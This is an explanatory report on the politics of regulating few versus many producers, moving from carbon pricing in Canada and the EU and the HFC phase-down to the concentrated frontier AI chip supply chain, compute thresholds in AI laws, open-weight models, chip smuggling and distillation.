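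The industrial price has survived, but governments have weakened it. In May 2026 the federal government abandoned a plan to reach C$170 a tonne by 2030. The new path holds the price at C$100 from 2027 to 2029, then raises it to C$115 in 2030 and C$140 by 2040. *Carbon Border Tax Tiff Could Undercut Canada-EU Alliance* (Beer, 2026) describes earlier decisions to dilute and delay Alberta's industrial price. To accommodate those decisions, Ottawa was seeking an exemption for Canada from the European Union's carbon charge on imports. In November Ontario moved to cut its charges on industrial emissions, two weeks after large electricity users warned of a 147% jump in their rates. The headline of *SCOOP* (Findlay, 2026) values this cut at C$800 million, though the industry called it nowhere near enough.

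Carney still defended industrial carbon pricing late in 2026, when the premier of Ontario and the car industry wanted it abolished. He called its effect on carmakers' competitiveness "very marginal", according to Western Standard's *Carney defends climate agenda following passage of Bill C-39*. Western Standard's *Carney unveils new net-zero agenda backed by billions of dollars* reports that his new climate plan again promised to strengthen industrial carbon markets. The plan also included large subsidies for electricity supply, electric cars and heat pumps, so households would get help to switch fuels without paying a carbon price.

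### Europe's two carbon markets

The European Union's carbon market for power stations and heavy industry now also includes airlines and shipping, and covers about 40% of the EU's emissions. An allowance cost about €79 a tonne in July 2026, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). Emissions from the covered sectors have fallen by around half since the scheme began, according to EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026), a statement by a federation of environmental groups. EEB credits the scheme with the whole fall, but subsidised wind and solar power also replaced a lot of coal.

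A second market, ETS2, will cover fuel for road transport and buildings, which together produce over a third of EU emissions. Fuel sellers, not drivers or homeowners, will have to buy the allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*. Each market applies to very roughly 10,000 plants or firms. If enforcement were the obstacle, ETS2 should have been about as easy to start as the first market.

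The EU postponed the start of ETS2 from 2027 to 2028 as part of a deal on its 2040 climate target. Governments in poorer member states worry most about fuel bills, because allowances will cost the same everywhere while incomes differ. Forsal's *Nowy podatek w Polsce! Wyższe rachunki dla milionów gospodarstw domowych* reports estimates by the bank ING that, at an allowance price of €45 a tonne, petrol would cost 46 groszy more a litre and coal about 400 zloty more a tonne. A family that burned three tonnes of coal in a winter would pay an extra 1,200 zloty, or about €270.

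The EU intends to use some of the revenue to help such families insulate their homes or replace their boilers. It expected this fund to provide €86.7 billion. By February 2026, eight months after the deadline for spending plans, 23 of the 27 countries had not submitted one and the European Commission had approved only Sweden's, according to *Elhalasztották az EU-s rezsiharcot*, an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Postponing ETS2 protects households from higher bills but leaves less money to help them use less fuel. The delay reduces the fund by around €10 billion, according to EEB's *Carbon pricing delay jeopardises EU support for vulnerable households and climate goals*.

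In June 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to change the reserve that steadies the ETS2 price, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve*. When the price rises above €45 a tonne, in 2020 money, the EU would release 40 million extra allowances instead of 20 million. The larger release is only about 4% of a year's supply, so it would moderate the price but not cap it.

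At a summit on 15 and 16 October, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic wanted EU leaders to call for delaying the start of ETS2 until at least 2030, but Germany and others objected, according to ČT24's *Česko a další státy prosadily do závěrů summitu EU nové požadavky*. The leaders instead asked the Commission for a new assessment of the scheme's effects, as The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for faster reforms amid energy crisis and Ukraine war* (2026) confirms. The president of Cyprus reportedly told supporters of the 2028 date that ETS2 would lose them elections, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Σύνοδος Κορυφής*.

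Euronews' *Visegrad leaders demand delay to ETS2, piling pressure on EU's carbon market* (2026) reports that the four countries repeated their demand in late November. The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026), which an automated newsroom compiled from other outlets' coverage, reports that eight climate ministers, including those of Germany and Denmark, had written to the Commission to oppose any further delay. In early December the start date was still 1 January 2028.

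Industry has also won concessions. In July 2026 the Commission proposed reducing the annual cut in the older market's cap from 4.3% to about 3.7% starting in 2031 and to 1.7% starting in 2036. Sectors such as steel and cement would receive free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034. Governments and the European Parliament expected to negotiate over these proposals for about a year.

| | Price on household fuel | Price on large emitters |
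|---|---|---|
| Canada | Began in 2019, ended in April 2025 | C$95 a tonne in 2026, with a much slower rise than planned |
| European Union | Start moved from 2027 to 2028, with four governments asking for 2030 | In force since 2005, with a looser cap proposed from 2031 |

In both places, large emitters still face a carbon price whose terms they bargained over, while the price on household fuel has ended or has not yet begun. Olson's theory would suggest almost the reverse, but politicians fear drivers' votes, as they did when Congress blocked EPA's parking surcharges. Companies can also accept a carbon price more easily when they get most of their allowances free, and a factory owner understands a free allowance better than most households understand a rebate.

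Charging only large emitters doesn't guarantee that a carbon price will last. Australia introduced one in 2012 that applied directly to only a few hundred companies, and a new government repealed it in 2014 after campaigning against its effect on electricity bills. Voters probably care more about who ends up bearing the cost than about who pays the government.

### What else could explain slow climate policy

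Several explanations of slow climate policy don't depend on the number of emitters. They overlap, but they lead to different predictions about who will resist and when policy will advance.

| Explanation | Who should resist most | When policy should advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel producers have no comparable product to sell | Companies and states that live on fuel | When producers own the substitute |
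| Cutting carbon costs a lot, and other countries get much of the benefit | Governments with more to pay than to gain | When substitutes become cheap |
| Some people within each country lose | Owners, workers and regions that depend on carbon | When the losers become weaker or the winners stronger, whatever other countries do |
| Opposition spreads along supply chains | Firms that buy from or sell to carbon-intensive industries, as well as the emitters | When those suppliers and customers change their methods |

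DuPont could hope to replace CFCs with more profitable products, but oil and gas provide nearly all of Saudi Aramco's revenue, and an oil field can't produce anything else. An oil company can build wind farms, but so can many other firms, and none has a patent on wind power that would keep profits high. BP promised in 2020 to cut its oil and gas output by 40% within a decade, then abandoned the policy in 2025 and increased its spending on both. Ørsted, once Denmark's state oil and gas company, is a rare exception. It became a wind power company and sold its oil and gas fields in 2017.

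This explanation also accounts for some of the industry's support for carbon prices. Producing a million Btu of heat releases about 54 kilograms of carbon dioxide from natural gas and 93 to 104 from coal. A tax of $50 a tonne would add about $2.70 to the cost of the gas and $5 to the cost of the coal, giving power stations a reason to switch to gas. The six European oil and gas companies that asked governments for a carbon price in 2015 all sold gas. Public support can also be insincere. ExxonMobil said for years that it favoured a carbon tax, but in 2021 campaigners secretly filmed one of its lobbyists calling this a talking point, because he did not expect a tax to pass.

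But the fact that producers have no new product to sell can't explain why Canada dropped its carbon price on household fuel and kept the one on factories, because oil companies lose sales under both.

### Costs, benefits and substitutes

The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain enormously, and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required rich countries to limit greenhouse gases, because it expected to lose. He took his estimates for Montreal from the EPA and those for Kyoto from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

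| Treaty | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | About $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

By these figures, the CFC treaty returned about $170 for every dollar it cost the United States, and the climate treaty returned about 4 cents. EPA also estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. A country that cuts carbon dioxide alone pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

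The Kyoto figures now look too pessimistic. Newer studies generally estimate much greater damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, and solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper than almost anyone expected. Many European countries also ratified Kyoto without a clear prospect of gaining from it, so a comparison of national costs and benefits can't be the whole explanation.

The part of the argument about substitutes has stronger support, including evidence from the EU's older carbon market. Power stations and steelworks are both large and easy to measure, and they have faced the same carbon price since 2005. A Hungarian energy expert interviewed by Népszava thinks the market helped make the most polluting coal plants uncompetitive. EEB, which strongly supports the market, admits that the market is only now beginning to change heavy industry. Power companies could replace coal with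 gas, wind or solar, while steelmakers had no cheap way to replace coal in their blast furnaces. Free allowances also weakened the pressure on heavy industry, so part of the difference is political.

Carney made a similar point about Canada, saying that a third to 40% of the required cuts would depend on technologies that are not yet commercially competitive.

### Who loses at home

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, found little evidence that fear of other countries free-riding is the main obstacle to climate policy. If it were, governments should act when others act and retreat when others retreat. Using statistics, archives and interviews, Aklin and Mildenberger found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did or whether a treaty dealt with free riding. For example, the EU launched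 its carbon market even though the United States had rejected Kyoto in 2001. They think that conflict within countries, between those who would lose from climate policy and those who would gain, explains the pattern at least as well.

They are careful about how much this proves, since both theories often predict the same behaviour. A government that gives in to its coal miners may justify the decision by pointing to China's emissions. Canada offers some evidence against their argument. Carney said that its 2030 target was designed to mirror what the United States was doing at the time, which suggests that other countries' plans do influence governments. But Canada may have done this more to protect trade than out of fear of free riders.

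*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes the conflict in terms of assets. Assets such as oil fields and coal plants lose value when governments restrict carbon, while others, such as coastal homes and farmland in dry regions, lose value when the climate warms. Owners fight hardest when they could lose everything. A coal town whose houses, jobs and tax revenue all depend on one mine cannot spread its risk, while an investor can sell the mining company's shares in a day.

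Their theory helps explain why climate policy can reverse. A carbon price that protects coastal property in 2060 imposes costs on drivers and miners now, so they have more reason to vote on the issue than those who will benefit. As storms and fires cause more damage and more people work in clean energy, support for climate policy should grow. This prediction is hard to test over a few years. Europe's recent heatwaves and wildfires broke records, yet the Commission proposed a weaker carbon market in the same summer.

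### Opposition along the supply chain

A carbon price also affects firms that burn little fuel themselves. A carmaker pays more for steel, aluminium and electricity, and a railway may earn much of its income from carrying coal. In *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition* (2021), the political scientists Jared Cory, Michael Lerner and Iain Osgood collected a large dataset on companies and trade groups that had publicly supported or opposed climate action in the United States. Most of the corporate opposition came from outside the industries with the highest emissions, and firms with carbon-intensive suppliers or customers were more likely to oppose climate action.

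This fits recent events in Canada, where carmakers and large electricity users were among the most visible opponents of the industrial carbon price. Carney argued that the price hardly affected carmakers and said their executives hadn't raised it when he met them. If he was right, some companies may oppose carbon pricing out of loyalty to suppliers or a general dislike of regulation. But he was defending his own policy, and a small cost can matter to a firm that already faces American tariffs.

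Regulators can target a few refineries and mines, so the large number of fossil fuel users doesn't make carbon dioxide hard to police. But a rule on those sites gives thousands of other firms a reason to object. CFC rules also affected many industries, but the chemicals were a tiny part of most firms' costs.

### HFCs, a greenhouse gas with few makers

HFCs, the chlorine-free substitutes for CFCs, are the closest comparison. Over a century, one kilogram traps as much heat as 140 to 11,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide, depending on the type. HFCs leak from hundreds of millions of air conditioners and refrigerators. Metcalf and Weisbach thought they would be hard to tax directly, because most emissions are leaks, which involve no sale. They suggested a deposit system in which a buyer would pay a tax, perhaps $1,000, on the gas in a car's air conditioner, and the government would refund the tax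 on whatever gas a scrapyard later recovered.

Governments limited the production and import of HFCs, as they had with CFCs. In October 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the treaty. Rich countries had to make their first cut in 2019 and must cut their use by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80%. India and some other hot countries have a slightly later schedule.

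The main American producers supported the amendment. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, and Honeywell, the successor to Allied-Signal, had developed and patented new refrigerants called HFOs, which break down in the air within days or weeks. Each invested around $300 million in an American factory to make them. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which had helped delay limits on CFCs in the early 1980s, had slightly changed its name and now lobbied for limits on HFCs.

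In December 2020 Congress passed a law to cut American production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036, and President Trump signed it. Its leading Senate sponsors were a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell has a factory, and a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to cut HFCs, by 69 votes to 27. The Senate has never approved a treaty that requires the United States to cut carbon dioxide.

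The same tax of $50 a tonne would affect users of the two products very differently.

| | HFC-134a in a car's air conditioner | Gasoline for the same car |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.6 kg, filled once | 500 gallons a year |
| Emissions in carbon dioxide terms | About 0.9 tonnes if it all escapes | About 4.4 tonnes a year |
| Tax | About $43 once | About $220 a year |

The tax would add about $70 to the price of a kilogram of HFC-134a, several times what the gas costs, so air-conditioner makers would have a strong reason to switch. But the buyer of a $40,000 car would pay only about 0.1% more. The tax on gasoline would be too small a share of the price to make most drivers change cars quickly, but they would notice it every time they filled up. HFCs have a few makers with something better to sell, a workable substitute, and users who hardly notice the cost. Any of these could explain why regulating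 HFCs was politically easier, so the comparison can't show that the number of producers was decisive.

HFCs don't yet meet the test for a regulated pollutant, because worldwide emissions have not clearly fallen. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer found that they were 19% higher in 2020 than in 2016, although most developing countries faced no limit until 2024. More than 160 countries have joined the Kigali Amendment, which the assessment projected would prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Europe, which began its own cuts in 2015, has also had large-scale smuggling.

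American users have resisted more than the producers. After the 2020 law, EPA issued a rule in 2023 that set deadlines for new equipment to use less harmful refrigerants. In September 2025 the Trump administration proposed to relax several of them, including those for supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. The trade association for equipment makers objected. Its members had already paid to redesign their products, and continued demand for the old refrigerants would raise prices as the legal supply shrank. Refiners that had paid for equipment to make unleaded gasoline took a similar position in 1982.

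The HFC production limits did not change, because Congress had written them into the law. For 2026, EPA again issued allowances worth 60% of the baseline. In February 2026 it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the limits on cars' carbon dioxide emissions, which depended on that finding.

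## How few firms make frontier AI possible, and whether rules on them would hold

AI looks more like CFCs or HFCs than like fossil fuels in how few firms make it possible. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, all depend on chips that very few companies can make, while more than a billion people use AI. A government could therefore regulate a few firms, as the EPA did with CFCs. Whether that would limit the harm depends on how well chip use predicts harm and how easily anyone outside the regulated firms could build similar models.

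### Counting from chips to users

Chipmakers print the smallest circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Factories called foundries use them to make processors that other companies have designed. Each processor is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data as fast as the processor needs it. Cloud companies install the finished chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, and AI developers use this computing power, or "compute", to train and run their models. Most leading developers keep a model's trained parameters, called weights, on their own servers. Others publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models.

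| Stage | Firms | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | ASML, all of them |
| Advanced chipmaking | 1 dominant firm and a few rivals | TSMC of Taiwan, 72% of all contract chipmaking (late 2025) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (mid-2026) |
| AI chip design | 6 main designers | Nvidia, over 60% of total computing capacity |
| Owners of AI compute | 5 firms with 71% (late 2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
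| Frontier developers | About 5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) |
| Leading open-weight developers | At least 6 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Google and OpenAI in the United States |
| Users | Over a billion | OpenAI alone has about a billion |

The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the foundry share from another Counterpoint release. Most of the other figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. By the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the three memory makers are as concentrated as about 2.6 equal-sized firms would be, which is more concentrated than American CFC producers were in 1988 (3.4). The memory figure was 2.1 a year earlier, before Samsung won back some of SK Hynix's customers.

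TSMC's 72% share covers all contract chipmaking, including old and simple chips. Its position in the newest chips is probably stronger, because customers have no alternative with comparable volume and a comparable proportion of working chips, according to Tom's Hardware. That could change, since Intel and Samsung both began selling products with the newest generation of chips in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

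The buyers are concentrated too. The five largest owners of AI compute had 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. Four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five frontier developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, though the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, which could in principle cut them off.

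The American government regulated five domestic CFC producers under its own law, but it has no direct authority over several of the firms that make AI chips possible. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. Washington has influenced them by persuading allied governments to adopt similar export controls and by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology. Regulating this supply chain therefore involves several governments, even though there are only a few firms to regulate.

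### The case for regulating compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Compute is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of chips, in buildings that may cover several football fields and use as much electricity as a town. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres of the size that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which models are inside, and a government might hide a data centre underground.

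Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip can do only so much work at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to one such algorithm, the encryption method RSA, and failed. Compute is quantifiable too, because officials can count chips and look up their speed, which they can't do with researchers' talent. Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated.

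Sastry and colleagues suggest using these properties to find out who is training large models, to direct chips towards beneficial uses and to enforce rules. For example, cloud companies could report very large training runs, or manufacturers could limit how many chips a buyer can link together. They think rules on how people use AI are also necessary but would not be enough, because a copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips and nobody could find every copy. The EPA limited the production of CFCs instead of their use for a similar reason.

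*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls goods with both civilian and military uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes that governments require companies to give notice of frontier training runs and eventually get approval for them. Auditors could check for secret runs by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported run.

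The comparison is helpful for counting manufacturers, but nuclear equipment has few legitimate buyers, so a customs officer who finds uranium centrifuge parts in a container has an obvious reason to ask questions. AI chips, however, go to banks, hospitals, universities and film studios. By January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so a shipment of a few hundred looks like ordinary trade.

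Belfield says his argument assumes that better models will keep requiring much more compute. He thinks his proposals become much less attractive if that stops being true, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites make large clusters less important.

### Whom existing laws bind

The main AI laws regulate developers, not chipmakers, and use training compute to decide which developers they cover. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

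| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Firms it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | No minimum | Perhaps a dozen |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million | About five to eight |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million | Practically the same firms as in California |

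The EU law requires developers of the largest models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to belong in this group, and the Commission can add smaller models it considers risky enough (European Commission, 2025). The law applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer models in the EU (amended text hosted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this group (copy of the law hosted by DATUREX, a German data protection company). "Perhaps a dozen" is a rough guess, because many developers do not publish their training compute.

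The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will probably grow. Bertuzzi reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which was chosen in 2023. At this rate, a rule meant for a few exceptional models could cover most large ones.

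California's law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Its drafters wanted to avoid burdening small companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the bill became narrower in the legislature. Among other changes made to answer opponents, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed independent audits, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The state must review the law's definitions every year, the National Law Review notes.

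Brookings, an American think tank, estimated that the Californian law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also thought that no existing model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. These claims conflict, because the law covers only companies that have trained a model with that much compute or started to. Brookings was probably wrong about the models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although it labels this estimate speculative.

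New York's legislature first based its thresholds on the cost of training, but later amendments matched them to California's. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315. Several states can regulate the same few companies without covering any new ones.

The laws in the table mostly require companies to test, plan and disclose. None limits how much compute a developer may use or how capable its models may be. With so few firms to supervise, almost all of the enforcement cost is fixed, as it was for the CFC quotas. But EPA could calculate expected CFC emissions from the kilograms a plant produced, while a regulator that knows a model's training compute still has to find out what the model can do.

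### Whether compute predicts harm

How much harm a chip helps cause depends on how it is used. The five frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at most about 40% of the world's total, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. The rest did other work, such as recommending videos or running smaller models. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users rather than to research and training. A quota on chips would restrict all of these uses equally, much as a tax on coal by weight would charge clean and dirty power plants the same.

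Training compute is a closer measure because it applies to one model, but it is a poor guide to capability when different companies train models at different times. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of compute and its capability index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
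| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 | No | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

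DeepSeek-R1 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with little more than a hundredth of the compute. If the estimates are roughly right, models with similar abilities can be on opposite sides of both legal thresholds. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are the least certain. Standard test scores can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with such tests in mind.

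The harm that results from a model's capabilities depends on who uses it and on the subject. Some narrow models could help with dangerous biology even though training them takes far less compute than training a chatbot. For that reason, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Sastry and colleagues list such narrow models among the limits of regulating compute.

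Belfield has a good answer to part of this. A government would rather regulate by capability, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. On this view, the threshold only decides who has to run tests, and the tests measure the danger. The acid rain law worked similarly: a generating unit's size determined whether it was covered, and its emissions were then measured. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's risks as reliably as sulphur dioxide, but a threshold can still be useful if it covers the models that most need testing. By 2026, the strongest open-weight models with published compute estimates had been trained with 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below every threshold in the laws.

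### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the easiest way around a rule on frontier developers. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch's capability index. That is about 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag has grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch estimated it at about three months.

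Other measurements give similar or longer lags:

- On cybersecurity tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind.
- In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, its successor. The lag was about seven months on a test of whether models could judge photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.
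- Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects reports a range of three to seven months since early 2025. It warns that the tests use simple standard software, while companies train their models to work with specialised coding tools.

An open model can also be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

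A model several months behind the frontier can still do harm. Software companies often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so any duty has to apply before release.

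The leading open-weight developers are hard to regulate even though there are few of them. Most of the strongest are Chinese. The EU can fine a Chinese company that does business in Europe, but the company may have little European revenue to lose, and the EU can't easily stop Europeans from downloading a free file. The Chinese government could regulate these developers if it wanted to. In the US, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary safety reviews leave out open models. In the case of CFC-11, small factories hid what they were doing for years, whereas bypassing the rules with open models is public and mostly legal.

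### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has repeatedly changed which chips it allows. Smugglers buy restricted chips through companies in other countries and send them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips after replacing the labels with those of a fake company. Chinese firms have also legally rented restricted chips in foreign data centres.

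Smuggling matters more if a rule is meant to prevent individual large training runs than if it is meant to limit total compute. Suppose an H100 can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 35% of that in practice. Over 90 days it would perform about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 37,000 chips. If the middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is right and all were as fast as an H100, they could support almost four such runs at once. They would still be less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

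A 1% leak in the rules on CFCs would have added about 1% to the damage, since each kilogram destroys roughly as much ozone as the next. An AI rule meant to slow a country's overall progress could still work with a leak of that size. A rule meant to prevent anyone from training a particular dangerous model could fail, because a single completed training run would produce the model.

Chinese companies also design their own chips, and Huawei and Cambricon are among the six designers Epoch AI tracks, but their weakness is manufacturing. SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, had 5.3% of the contract chipmaking market at the end of 2025 and can't buy EUV machines. It can make fairly advanced chips with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000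 AI chips that year, while some analysts expected several times as many. By the official's estimate, Huawei's output for the year would be roughly 1% of the world's computing capacity.

The controls on equipment have gaps. China still received 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, mostly for older types of chip, and some buyers have reportedly upgraded theirs on the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware. The limits on memory may be firmer. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of ordinary memory from 4% to 10% in a year, but it doesn't appear among the makers of high-bandwidth memory, and TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* describes Chinese suppliers as limited by equipment restrictions. Export controls also give China a strong reason to develop replacements, which Sastry and colleagues call decoupling. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so replacing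 them will probably be slow.

Chips already sold are like the CFCs in old refrigerators, because a rule on new sales doesn't reach them. However, the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the chips in use today will make up less than a third of capacity in a year and less than a tenth in two. A rule on new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute, though the old chips could still train any model they can train now.

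### Copying a finished model

A developer can save a great deal of compute by training its model on another model's answers, a method known as distillation. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere further trained an open-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, and the result beat one of OpenAI's best models from the previous autumn on some competition mathematics problems. Alibaba had already used a lot of compute to train the original model, so distillation can transfer an ability with little compute, but it depends on existing models.

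Developers of closed models forbid competitors to train on their models' answers but can't easily prevent it, because they sell those answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and nobody outside the companies knows how much such copying has helped them. If it has helped a lot, part of the open-weight developers' efficiency in the table above comes from their competitors' compute.

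Copying also weakens compute thresholds. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the legal duties only if it uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, but seven chip-hours cost less than $50.

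Someone who steals a model's weights needs no training run that a regulator could detect. The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Companies may have improved since then. Having few developers makes the weights easier to protect, since governments have only a few sets to help defend.

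### When the same ability needs less compute

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that for language models this compute had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. The example below starts with a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today, and compares that rate with a sixfold fall each year. The chip numbers assume a 90-day run on H100s, as before.

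| Years from now | Falls 3 times a year | H100s needed | Falls 6 times a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 37,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 37,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,100 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 170 |

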